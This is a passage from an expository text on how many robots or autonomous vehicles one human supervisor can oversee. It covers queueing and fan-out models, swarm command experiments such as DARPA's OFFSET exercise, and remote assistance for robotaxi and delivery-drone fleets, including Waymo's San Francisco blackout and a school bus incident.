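Instead of calculating the best order, software can copy the supervisor's own priorities. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, recorded which of four simulated robots a person chose to control, then used those choices to select robots for the same person when there were twelve. Their model gives each robot a score φ(sᵢ) that depends on its state sᵢ, and the probability that the person chooses robot i is

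e^φ(sᵢ) / (sum over all robots j of e^φ(sⱼ))

The formula treats each choice as a comparison. If a supervisor helps robot 1 while robot 3 is also in trouble, the software learns only that robot 1 needed help more. A simpler method learned to separate states where the supervisor stepped in from states where she did not, so it could misclassify robot 3 as needing no help. In tests with a simulated supervisor, the comparison method matched the supervisor's choice 79 percent of the time and the simpler method 32 percent.

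Twelve real participants then managed twelve robots, with and without this help. Teams performed significantly better when the software chose the robot. In a pilot study, people found highlighted suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching, while most participants in the maze study preferred the opposite. Twelve robots may be too many to survey, so people may gain more from letting the software choose. Software that copies a person's priorities may also send her less often to a robot she would rather ignore. Neither study tested these explanations.

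The method cannot correct a supervisor's poor priorities. If someone supervising four robots habitually overlooks a certain kind of danger, the software will learn to overlook it when there are twelve. Swamy and colleagues also note that people may choose differently as the number of robots grows.

#### A hundred robots and ten supervisors

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied robot fleets that share several supervisors and learn from their corrections. Software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

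The best version puts stuck robots first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots at risk of getting stuck. At first, though, it gives stuck robots a score of zero and leaves them idle. Supervisors spend that time steering robots that can still move, because each correction provides training data for the whole fleet. Measured by the fleet's reward per unit of human time, this version did up to 8.8 times as well as the alternatives.

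The largest tests used 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors. In a trial with four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. The researchers also assumed that supervisors understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. This ignores the time people lost when switching between robots in the maze study.

### Pacing the supervisor

Software can also control when requests arrive. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, modelled a person whose speed depends on how busy she has recently been. Her state x lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

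dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

where b is 1 while she is working and 0 while she is idle, and τ determines how quickly the effect of past work fades. The time she needs for a task depends on x. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, this relationship was U-shaped, so people were slowest when they had been very idle or very busy.

Savla and Frazzoli's controller releases the next task only when x is below a threshold. They proved that no other timing would let the warehouse supervisor keep up with a higher rate of arrivals. Pauses can help her handle more requests. For example, if she needs 60 seconds per request when she is busy 80 percent of the time, but 90 seconds when she never stops, she handles 48 requests an hour with pauses and 40 without. The proof assumes identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals. The controller never drops a task, but it may keep a robot waiting while the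 supervisor is free, which could be a serious mistake if that robot has a short deadline.

Other controllers do drop tasks. In an example from *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), a person has 30 seconds for ten decisions, and the expected reward for spending t seconds on one is 1/(1 + e^(5−t)). Spending three seconds on each would earn about 1.2 in total. The best policy is to drop six and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which earns about 3.7.

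By contrast, Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, found that the person should process every task, working without a break until she reaches the maximum permitted utilization and then alternating between work and rest. The answers differ because, in the ten-decision example, time spent on a task is worth almost nothing until the person has had time to understand the problem. Bastopcu and Ulukus assume instead that each additional second is worth no more than the one before, so it is better to spend a little time on every task than to skip some.

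Deadlines are difficult to represent in these calculations. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* converts them into a penalty that grows steadily with delay. Such a penalty suits surveillance images, which may lose value gradually, better than it suits a robot about to hit someone.

### Neglect the supervisor did not choose

A supervisor who picks from a full list of waiting robots also decides which ones to neglect. If the warehouse screen showed her only the shortest job, she would help robots 5, 8 and 2 in turn and might learn of robot 2's deadline only after it had passed. She could not have weighed robot 2 against the others, yet her log would record her answering every request as soon as it appeared. A robot that carried on alone would not appear in the log.

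Designers may influence the supervisor's attention even without a queue. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched video from two robots and asked why their gaze had shifted. The aim is to let designers adjust a robot's behaviour to attract or avoid attention.

The people who set the rewards, scores and thresholds therefore make part of the choice in advance, as do those who write the rules for when an AI agent must consult a person. This matters when judging who is to blame for the order in which robots got help. A supervisor can overrule the software's choice only if she knows the software is making it and has a practical way to intervene. In the maze study, people could reject the computer's choice by unticking a box beside the robot. Three of the twelve did so, and some of the others said afterwards that they would have if they had remembered how.

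## Group command and a revised fan-out model, 2010 to 2025

Even a supervisor who chooses well which robot to help next can help only one at a time. Giving one order to a whole group saves her much of that effort. In November 2021 one person used such orders to send about a hundred drones and ground robots through a mock town at a US Army training site. Under the fan-out equation, one person can supervise a hundred robots only if each takes about 1 percent of her time, or 36 seconds an hour. That is enough to cover each robot's share of the time spent on group orders, but it leaves very little for noticing that one robot has gone wrong.

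### How effort grows with the number of robots

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort control tasks by how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots, n. They borrow the idea from computer science, where programmers judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. Researchers call this command complexity, and it has three levels:

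- Effort is constant, written O(1), if one act commands any number of robots. Drawing a search area on a map takes as long for ten robots as for a thousand.
- Effort is proportional to the number of robots, written O(n), if each needs its own attention. Approving targets or setting each robot's route is work of this kind.
- Effort grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n), if the supervisor has to coordinate them herself. When one robot pushes a corner of a box, the box turns, so she has to make a second robot push the other corner, and then the first needs her again.

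The warehouse has been an O(n) job so far, with 6 minutes of help per robot per hour. Suppose the robots also shared narrow aisles, and every pair of them needed 30 seconds of untangling per hour. Since n robots form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the supervisor's hourly work in minutes would be

6n + n(n − 1)/4

Seven robots would take 52.5 minutes and eight would take 62, so she could handle seven instead of ten. Hiring a colleague would help less than it does with independent robots. Together they could handle thirteen robots rather than fourteen, even if they never had to consult each other.

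Constant effort is possible only if the robots coordinate among themselves, and this makes them harder to command. Sycara and Lewis point out that designers fix the behaviour of such swarms in advance, so an operator has few ways to change it while the swarm is running. The operator can easily send the whole group somewhere else, but will find it difficult to make the group do anything the designers did not foresee.

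People can still help control a swarm. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. They switched robots between preset behaviours, either by selecting robots on the screen or by placing beacons that influenced any robot nearby. They did worse than an algorithm written for the task when the surroundings were open, but those who selected robots did better than the algorithm when there were many obstacles.

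The evidence on whether effort stays constant is mixed. A survey, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), reports that with selection and beacons, neither the number of instructions nor the workload changed significantly with swarm size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found that performance on some tasks does not plateau as robots are added, unlike in the maze searches of 2004. But *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) cites evidence that mental load grows with both the size of the swarm and the complexity of its surroundings. These findings can all be true, because a person who gives one order to 200 robots instead of 20 may still have more to take in afterwards.

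Command complexity also depends on the task rather than the fleet. Commanding a hundred drones to search a town can be O(1) while all goes well, and O(n) once they start getting stuck one by one and each needs separate attention.

### When leaving a swarm alone helps

In the neglect curve of 2003, a robot's performance falls the longer it is left alone, so the supervisor never does harm by returning promptly. With a swarm, returning too soon can do harm, because the robots need time after an order to agree with their neighbours, and a new order in the meantime disturbs them. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) gave the name "neglect benevolence" to cases where leaving a swarm alone for a while improves the result.

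If the robots' headings differ by 40 degrees after a command, and the difference halves each time they average their headings with their neighbours', it falls to 2.5 degrees after four rounds. A supervisor who sends a new heading after every round never gets it below 20, because each command resets the difference to 40. More generally, if T(t) is the moment when the swarm reaches the state she wants after she sends her next command at time t, waiting helps when T(t) < T(0) for some t > 0.

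In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets. Each robot misread every heading by a random amount and then corrected itself by averaging. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm did badly. Each person did one mission with no delay, one with messages taking 10 seconds each way, and one with the same delay but a display that predicted where the robots would be.

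| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command had done before they sent another, and the swarm held together better as a result. Walker and colleagues count this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The overall mission results support it less strongly, since people found the most targets when there was no delay. But delay also makes the swarm harder to control, because the person sees old positions. A fairer test would have made people wait while showing them the swarm's current positions.

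The theory is better established. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene. They thought people would need the algorithm because people are poor at judging the time themselves. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to intervene close to the best time, and that displaying the quantities the robots are trying to agree on can help.

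A slow response is therefore not always a sign of inattention, and someone reading a log of response times cannot tell whether a supervisor was waiting for the swarm to settle or had missed something. But waiting helps only the formation, and it makes things worse if one robot is heading for a person.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest test of group command. Its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) paid two teams to build swarms that one person could command in a city. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

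The fleet consisted of small commercial drones and wheeled ground robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The team laid out 27 to 140 of them, depending on the shift, and often added simulated vehicles that the commander controlled in the same way. Printed tags around the town represented clues, civilians, enemies, explosives and a high-value target. The swarm had to gather information, find the target and then secure it. Enemies and explosives could "neutralize" a vehicle, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

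The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the vehicles directly. Most orders were "tactics", which work like plays in a team sport. When the commander ordered a survey of a building, software picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. The commander could also choose vehicles one by one, but this took longer. Before a mission, the team combined tactics into a plan whose stages the commander could each start with one signal. On 16 November, a plan with eight tactics launched the first wave within seconds, and 74 different real vehicles flew or drove in the first 35 minutes.

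#### Measuring workload

Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system, so they were about as well prepared as anyone could be. During twelve shifts, a chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and sound. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. These estimates and a value for visual workload gave an overall score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each kind of workload.

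Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 reached the overload threshold, which is about 3 percent, or 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Eight of the twelve shifts included overload, and none included underload. The number of vehicles does not explain when overload happened.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 1 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th, morning | 1 | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
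| 16th, morning | 2 | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | 2 | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, morning | 2 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | 1 and 2 together | 140 real, later 50 simulated as well | 0% (Commander 1 only) |

Commander 1 had the highest share of overload with 26 simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room, and one of the lowest with about 90 real vehicles in the town. We would expect this if most orders went to groups, because the commander's effort would then depend on how many orders were needed and how much went wrong.

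#### What caused overload

There was an official visit on the 16th. The team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air for the first 35 minutes, and 16 percent of the scores in that period were in overload, compared with 5 percent afterwards. Launching so many at once left vehicles blocking one another's paths. Vehicles usually clear these blockages without help, but with visitors watching, Commander 2 stepped in early.

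The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes into that shift, when Commander 2 was trying to find out which vehicles over the launch area were still blocked and whether returning vehicles had finished their work or been neutralized by an enemy. The longest overload of the shift lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. In both cases, the commander had turned from directing the group to checking on its members.

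The longest overload, on the 17th, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Hardly anything was flying at the time, but the communication network kept failing as Commander 2 tried to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles.

In interviews after the exercise, Commander 1 remembered feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to pick vehicles. In one shift, the software was going to assign real and simulated drones to the same order, so Commander 1 had to search the launch area for simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people working nearby. Both commanders found it laborious to pick single vehicles, and one said that doing so left no attention for anything else. Both also said that talking to teammates took effort.

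#### How good the workload figures are

Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload, because the eye tracker did not fit under the headset. Instead, they used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single simulated aircraft. They had expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander, but a constant value cannot rise when the commander is searching a crowded display, so the scores may have missed overload at those moments. The noise meter also failed in every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average of the good ones.

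Other errors raised the workload estimates instead. Stress speeds up heartbeat and breathing, which the networks partly counted as physical effort. At the start of the official visit, the physical score was in overload although the commander was moving far too little to justify it. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the networks estimated it at 47. The 3 percent figure is therefore rough, though the timing of the peaks fits well with what the commanders were doing.

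### Did one person supervise a hundred robots?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" because the commanders completed their missions and their workload mostly stayed in the normal range. This is good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred vehicles for up to three and a half hours. But the study did not measure how many of the vehicles' errors the commanders noticed, or how soon. A commander who never looked at a failing vehicle would have had a lower workload than one who tried to save it, and could still have completed the mission with the remaining vehicles.

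On the 17th, Commander 2 could neither see nor act on a danger that others noticed first. Commander 2 launched a plan in strong wind at 1:31 p.m., but the display did not show where the vehicles were. Almost at once, drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky. Teammates asked Commander 2 to recall the rest, which was impossible until the display worked again. The recall began at 1:37, about six minutes after the launch.

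Communication was a problem on other days too. Vehicles inside buildings were out of contact, so no commander could have corrected them. In one shift, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. Commander 1 said, "We were flying blind." In the warehouse accident, a delay that long would have used up robot 7's 30-second deadline before the supervisor saw anything.

Even with perfect communication, a commander would not have time to direct a hundred vehicles individually. Looking at each one for six seconds would take ten minutes. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so the commander could look at each drone only once or twice per flight and would have no time to give orders.

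In practice, other people did much of the checking. Safety spotters stood in the field, technicians changed the batteries, another team member ran the computer that passed on the orders, and the experimenter relayed messages by radio. The other OFFSET team had a similar arrangement. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But the team had divided its work into five roles so that no one person would be overloaded. The ratio of one to 174 does not count the "swarm health engineer", who monitored individual vehicles and fixed their faults remotely.

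This division of labour also affects what the commander pays attention to. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) quotes someone who directed three or four robots on search missions and knew that safety staff were watching the robots: "I can offload that worry to them." This is sensible as long as the safety staff are there. If an employer copied the ratio without the spotters and the health engineer, nobody would be doing their work.

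The exercise was also forgiving, because vehicle losses were expected and tags made objects easy to recognise. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or live video from the vehicles, would add to the workload.

In the last shift, two commanders each took half of the team's area, but keeping track was still difficult. Commander 1, the only one whose workload the researchers measured, felt less burdened and had no scores in overload. Commander 2, who was also in charge of the mission plan, felt more burdened, partly because it was hard to tell which commander had caused what was happening near the boundary between their halves.

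### Potential and actual fan-out

Even when people command robots one at a time, they often manage fewer than the fan-out equations predict. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace this to neglect time, which mixes up how long the robot can manage alone with how long the supervisor believes it can. This may be why neglect time varied with team size in the 2007 maze experiment.

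In the 2025 model, the time a robot can manage alone sets the potential fan-out, an upper limit that a team reaches only under ideal conditions. The actual fan-out falls further below this limit the more the supervisor misjudges the robot's ability.

The warehouse illustrates the idea, though the arithmetic here is simpler than the published model. If the supervisor correctly judges that a robot can run for 9 minutes, she visits each of her ten robots every ten minutes and keeps nine running. If she expects only 4 minutes, she returns to each robot 5 minutes too early, so five robots fill all her time and only four are running at any moment. If she expects 19 minutes, each robot runs for 9 minutes and stands still for 10 before she returns. She can visit all ten, but on average only 4.5 are running. Either mistake cuts the fleet's work by about half, although the robots perform as well as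 before.

A person's belief about how long a robot will work by itself is harder to measure than the actual time. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two computer games built to measure that belief, both based on escape rooms. The player sends simulated robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first game, the player estimates after each command how long the robot will work by itself. When the player leaves a robot, its true position disappears from view, and the screen shows only where it should be according to the estimate, with a countdown. The robots travel in straight lines, so the computer can calculate exactly how long each could have continued. It also counts how many robots are active in each second, which gives the actual fan-out.

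The second game adds walls, traffic and robots that can plan a route and work through a list of tasks. If the player interrupts a robot, the computer adds the time the robot had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. The result is an estimate, because traffic might have forced the robot to take another route.

*Fan-Out Revisited* tested the model with human participants and found that it predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test domain with more uncertainty. It also found that the new model, unlike the older ones, had an upper bound once the researchers corrected for measurement error. A ratio such as NT/IT + 1 has no upper bound, so if the supervisor's minute of help is measured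 as half a minute, the calculated warehouse fan-out rises from 10 to 19. Limiting the estimate to what the robots can do prevents some of these absurd results.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, develops the model over three successive experiments. The model was significantly more accurate than the older models in all three. Perkins concludes that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well that person's attention matches the robots' abilities, not only on how autonomous they are. A company may therefore gain very little from better software if it does not convince its supervisors that the robots have improved.

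The model probably matters most where supervisors must decide for themselves when to check. If the warehouse robots raise a reliable alarm when they stop, a supervisor who trusts them for too long loses nothing, because she returns when it sounds, but one who trusts them too little will still return early. The first escape-room game hides the robots between visits, so the player's estimate matters more than it would if she could glance at a map.

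### Directing a group and overseeing its members

The dissertation also extends the model to orders given to groups, which the older equations cannot represent because they cover only a person dealing with one robot at a time. Perkins found that supervising large numbers of robots requires group command, but that it measurably reduces the person's ability to see what a single robot is doing and to direct it, increasingly so as the team grows. The OFFSET commanders faced the same trade-off. They could manage a hundred vehicles when the software chose which ones to use, but having to choose them individually brought back the workload that group orders had removed.

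Better robots reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose the warehouse buys a hundred robots that can free themselves nine times out of ten, so that each runs for 90 minutes on average before it needs a minute of the supervisor's help. She can send all of them to another aisle with one order. But under the repairman model, their individual requests keep her busy 97 percent of the time even if she never gives a group order, and a robot that needs her waits about 12 minutes on average. A group order takes the same effort for any number of robots, but the individual requests still increase as robots are added.

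She therefore has two duties. She can fairly easily choose a sensible order for the group and check that it had roughly the intended result, but she may have neither the information nor the time for the second duty, catching each robot's mistakes while they can still be corrected. If robot 73 injures someone while carrying out her order, the log will show that she commanded the robot. To find out whether she was also overseeing it, an investigator would have to ask what her screen showed about robot 73, how old that information was, and whether anyone else was assigned to watch it.

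## How many vehicles one remote operator covers in robotaxi and drone fleets

Robotaxi companies generally do not assign a person to watch each car. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. One assistant can therefore serve many cars, but until 2026 the companies had published little about how many.

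### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, summarises the replies. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if the software finds a safe way to do so. A truck that gets no answer is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

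| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
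| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

Tesla's remote operators may drive a car only as a last resort, and can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Driving a car remotely takes an operator's full attention, even at walking pace, so each takeover leaves one fewer person to answer requests.

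Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This concerns Tesla most, but the company gave no figure for its own delay. Where remote staff only answer questions, the wait for a free assistant probably matters more than the signal delay. Waymo's signals take a tenth of a second longer to reach the Philippines than its US centres, while a queue can add minutes.

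Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. The queueing models assume a constant working speed, which is a safer assumption for some of these jobs than for others.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. This is evidence that the software improved at avoiding obstacles, but because these figures are shares, the total number of remote interactions could have risen or fallen.

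Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would mislead people because its cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure how well the cars drive, but it doesn't justify withholding how many requests people answer or how long each takes. Waymo treats these figures as trade secrets, along with its ratio of assistants to vehicles.

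### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. These figures are already dated, since The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, up from six in the letter.

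Waymo owned 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, but this ratio is not a fan-out, because some of those vehicles were parked, charging or under repair. Assistants are not assigned their own cars. They take requests from the whole fleet, usually for a few seconds each, and do not watch the cars between requests. Each assistant may handle only the kinds of request she is certified for, and only a specialised team in the United States deals with collisions and other complex events.

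The letter does make it possible to calculate an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 paid trips a week, which leaves at most about 106 seconds of an assistant's time per trip, even if no assistant is ever idle. Over more than 4 million miles a week, that is about 10 seconds per mile. The published totals are consistent with the fleet needing a ten-second answer every mile, but also with it needing an answer every hundred miles while assistants spend most of their time waiting.

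### A calculation with assumed values

The number of vehicles a pool of assistants can cover depends on how often each vehicle sends a request, how long the average request takes to handle, and how soon an assistant must start on it. Suppose 1,800 cars are in service, each sends a request every ten minutes, each request takes an assistant 20 seconds, and an assistant must start on it within 10 seconds. These values are invented, and Waymo's could be very different.

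The cars send 10,800 requests an hour, which together need

10,800 × 20 / 3,600 = 60 hours of work per hour

so they keep 60 assistants busy on average. If 70 are on duty and any of them can answer any request, their utilization is 86 percent. By the shared-queue formula given earlier, about one request in seven has to wait, and the mean wait is 0.3 seconds. The share of requests that wait longer than a deadline d is

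C × e^(−(c − A)d/IT)

where C is the chance of waiting at all, c is the number of assistants and A is the number the requests keep busy. With a 10-second deadline, this comes to about one request in a thousand.

The answer depends heavily on values the companies withheld, so 43 vehicles per assistant could be an easy load or an impossible one. If each car sent a request once an hour instead of every ten minutes, the same 70 people could cover 10,800 cars with the same waits. If requests still came every ten minutes but took a minute each, just 600 cars would keep the 70 people as busy as before, and the longer requests would also make a 10-second deadline harder to meet.

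### When a whole city's cars need help at once

The formula assumes that cars send their requests independently. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

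Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

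The blackout also overloaded Waymo's phone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

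#### Why the usual model fails

In the invented fleet, cars that send requests independently keep an average of 60 assistants busy, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the number needed would hardly ever reach 90. If a blackout covers an area with 600 of the 1,800 cars, and each of these sends a request every two minutes instead of every ten, the fleet needs 140 assistants, ten standard deviations above the average. A planner who assumed that requests were independent would conclude that this never happens, but any power failure across a large enough area would cause it.

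Seventy assistants can answer 210 requests a minute, but 420 now arrive. After one minute, a new request has about 210 ahead of it and will wait a minute. The queue levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then each request waits about 3 minutes and about 650 cars are waiting. If all requests go into one queue and are answered in order of arrival, about 280 of those cars are in places that still have power, so a blackout in one city delays cars in every city the queue serves.

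The warehouse has the same problem on a smaller scale. When the robots stopped independently, waits were shorter if the two supervisors shared all twenty than if they kept ten each. But if a power cut stops all the robots at once, the average wait is 4.5 minutes either way, because neither supervisor has spare time to help the other.

#### Fewer requests or more assistants

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo's own timeline gives this some support. The company suspended service 55 minutes after the surge, a delay the assistants could not have made up for by working a little faster.

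Most of the changes Waymo has described reduce demand on its remote staff. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it could add assistants as needed, but it did not say how many it had added for surges (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Zoox told Markey that it monitors staff workload and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, moves work to another centre or brings in more people. Taking cars out of service works even without extra staff, as long as somebody does it before the queue forms.

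The order in which a remote assistant answers cars also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If the assistant answers the longest-waiting car first, that car may be unable to move until somebody frees the one in front. Smith suspects that software that treats every car as independent will handle this badly.

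He also questions whether a car has made itself safe if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. If it has not, he argues, the system may belong in a lower class of automation than Waymo's, which is supposed to manage without a human fallback. Where a car stops also affects how soon it needs an answer. A car that has pulled over can wait a long time, but one stopped in an intersection may be holding up an ambulance within minutes.

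#### Other failures with a shared cause

Many cars can also fail together for reasons other than a power cut. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan (Reuters, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the police suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). It is unclear whether remote advice would have helped, because these cars could not move, unlike most of those in San Francisco, which could drive on once they had an answer.

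*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Remote assistants cannot recharge a battery, so the number of recovery crews limits how many such cars can be handled at once, and the ratio of remote staff to vehicles does not indicate that limit.

### A quick answer that was wrong

A remote assistant can answer in time but give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with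 active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The car had already acted correctly when it requested help, and it could have stayed where it was. A late answer would have caused a short delay, but the wrong answer put children at risk, which shows why response time alone is a poor measure of supervision. The preliminary report does not explain the assistant's mistake or mention how busy the assistant was. Waymo measures its assistants by both correctness and handling time, and a long queue could push them to favour speed.

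Markey's office regards the incident as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's assurance mostly concerns suggested paths, which the car can compare with what its sensors detect. It is harder to see how the software could check an assistant's answer to a factual question that it could not settle itself. Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection caused the incident. The assistant was in Michigan, though, so the incident is not evidence against Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

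The safety board had not determined a probable cause when it published the report in March 2026. It was also investigating similar incidents in Austin. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, a month before this incident.

### Twelve delivery drones per pilot

Part 107, the US regulation for small drones that took effect in 2016, barred a pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. Delivery companies want each pilot to oversee many drones, and NASA has studied teams in which several pilots together manage a larger number of drones.

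In a study by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, each pilot supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute trial, a temporary no-fly zone appeared, and the pilot had to reroute the two or four drones it affected. As in the San Francisco blackout, but on a smaller scale, one event made several machines need help at the same time. Twelve pilots took part, but the researchers changed the scenarios after the first two and analysed only the other ten.

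After each trial, the pilots rated their workload on several scales. The researchers then trained a statistical classifier to predict from a pilot's actions whether a rating would be above or below the middle of the range.

| Rating | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| Effort | 76.3% |
| Mental demand | 74.7% |
| Time pressure | 65.6% |
| Frustration | 64.3% |

The most useful measure was how long a pilot took to send the first new route, which includes turning to the drone and understanding its situation. In the 2008 drone experiments, this reorientation also took up an important part of a supervisor's capacity.

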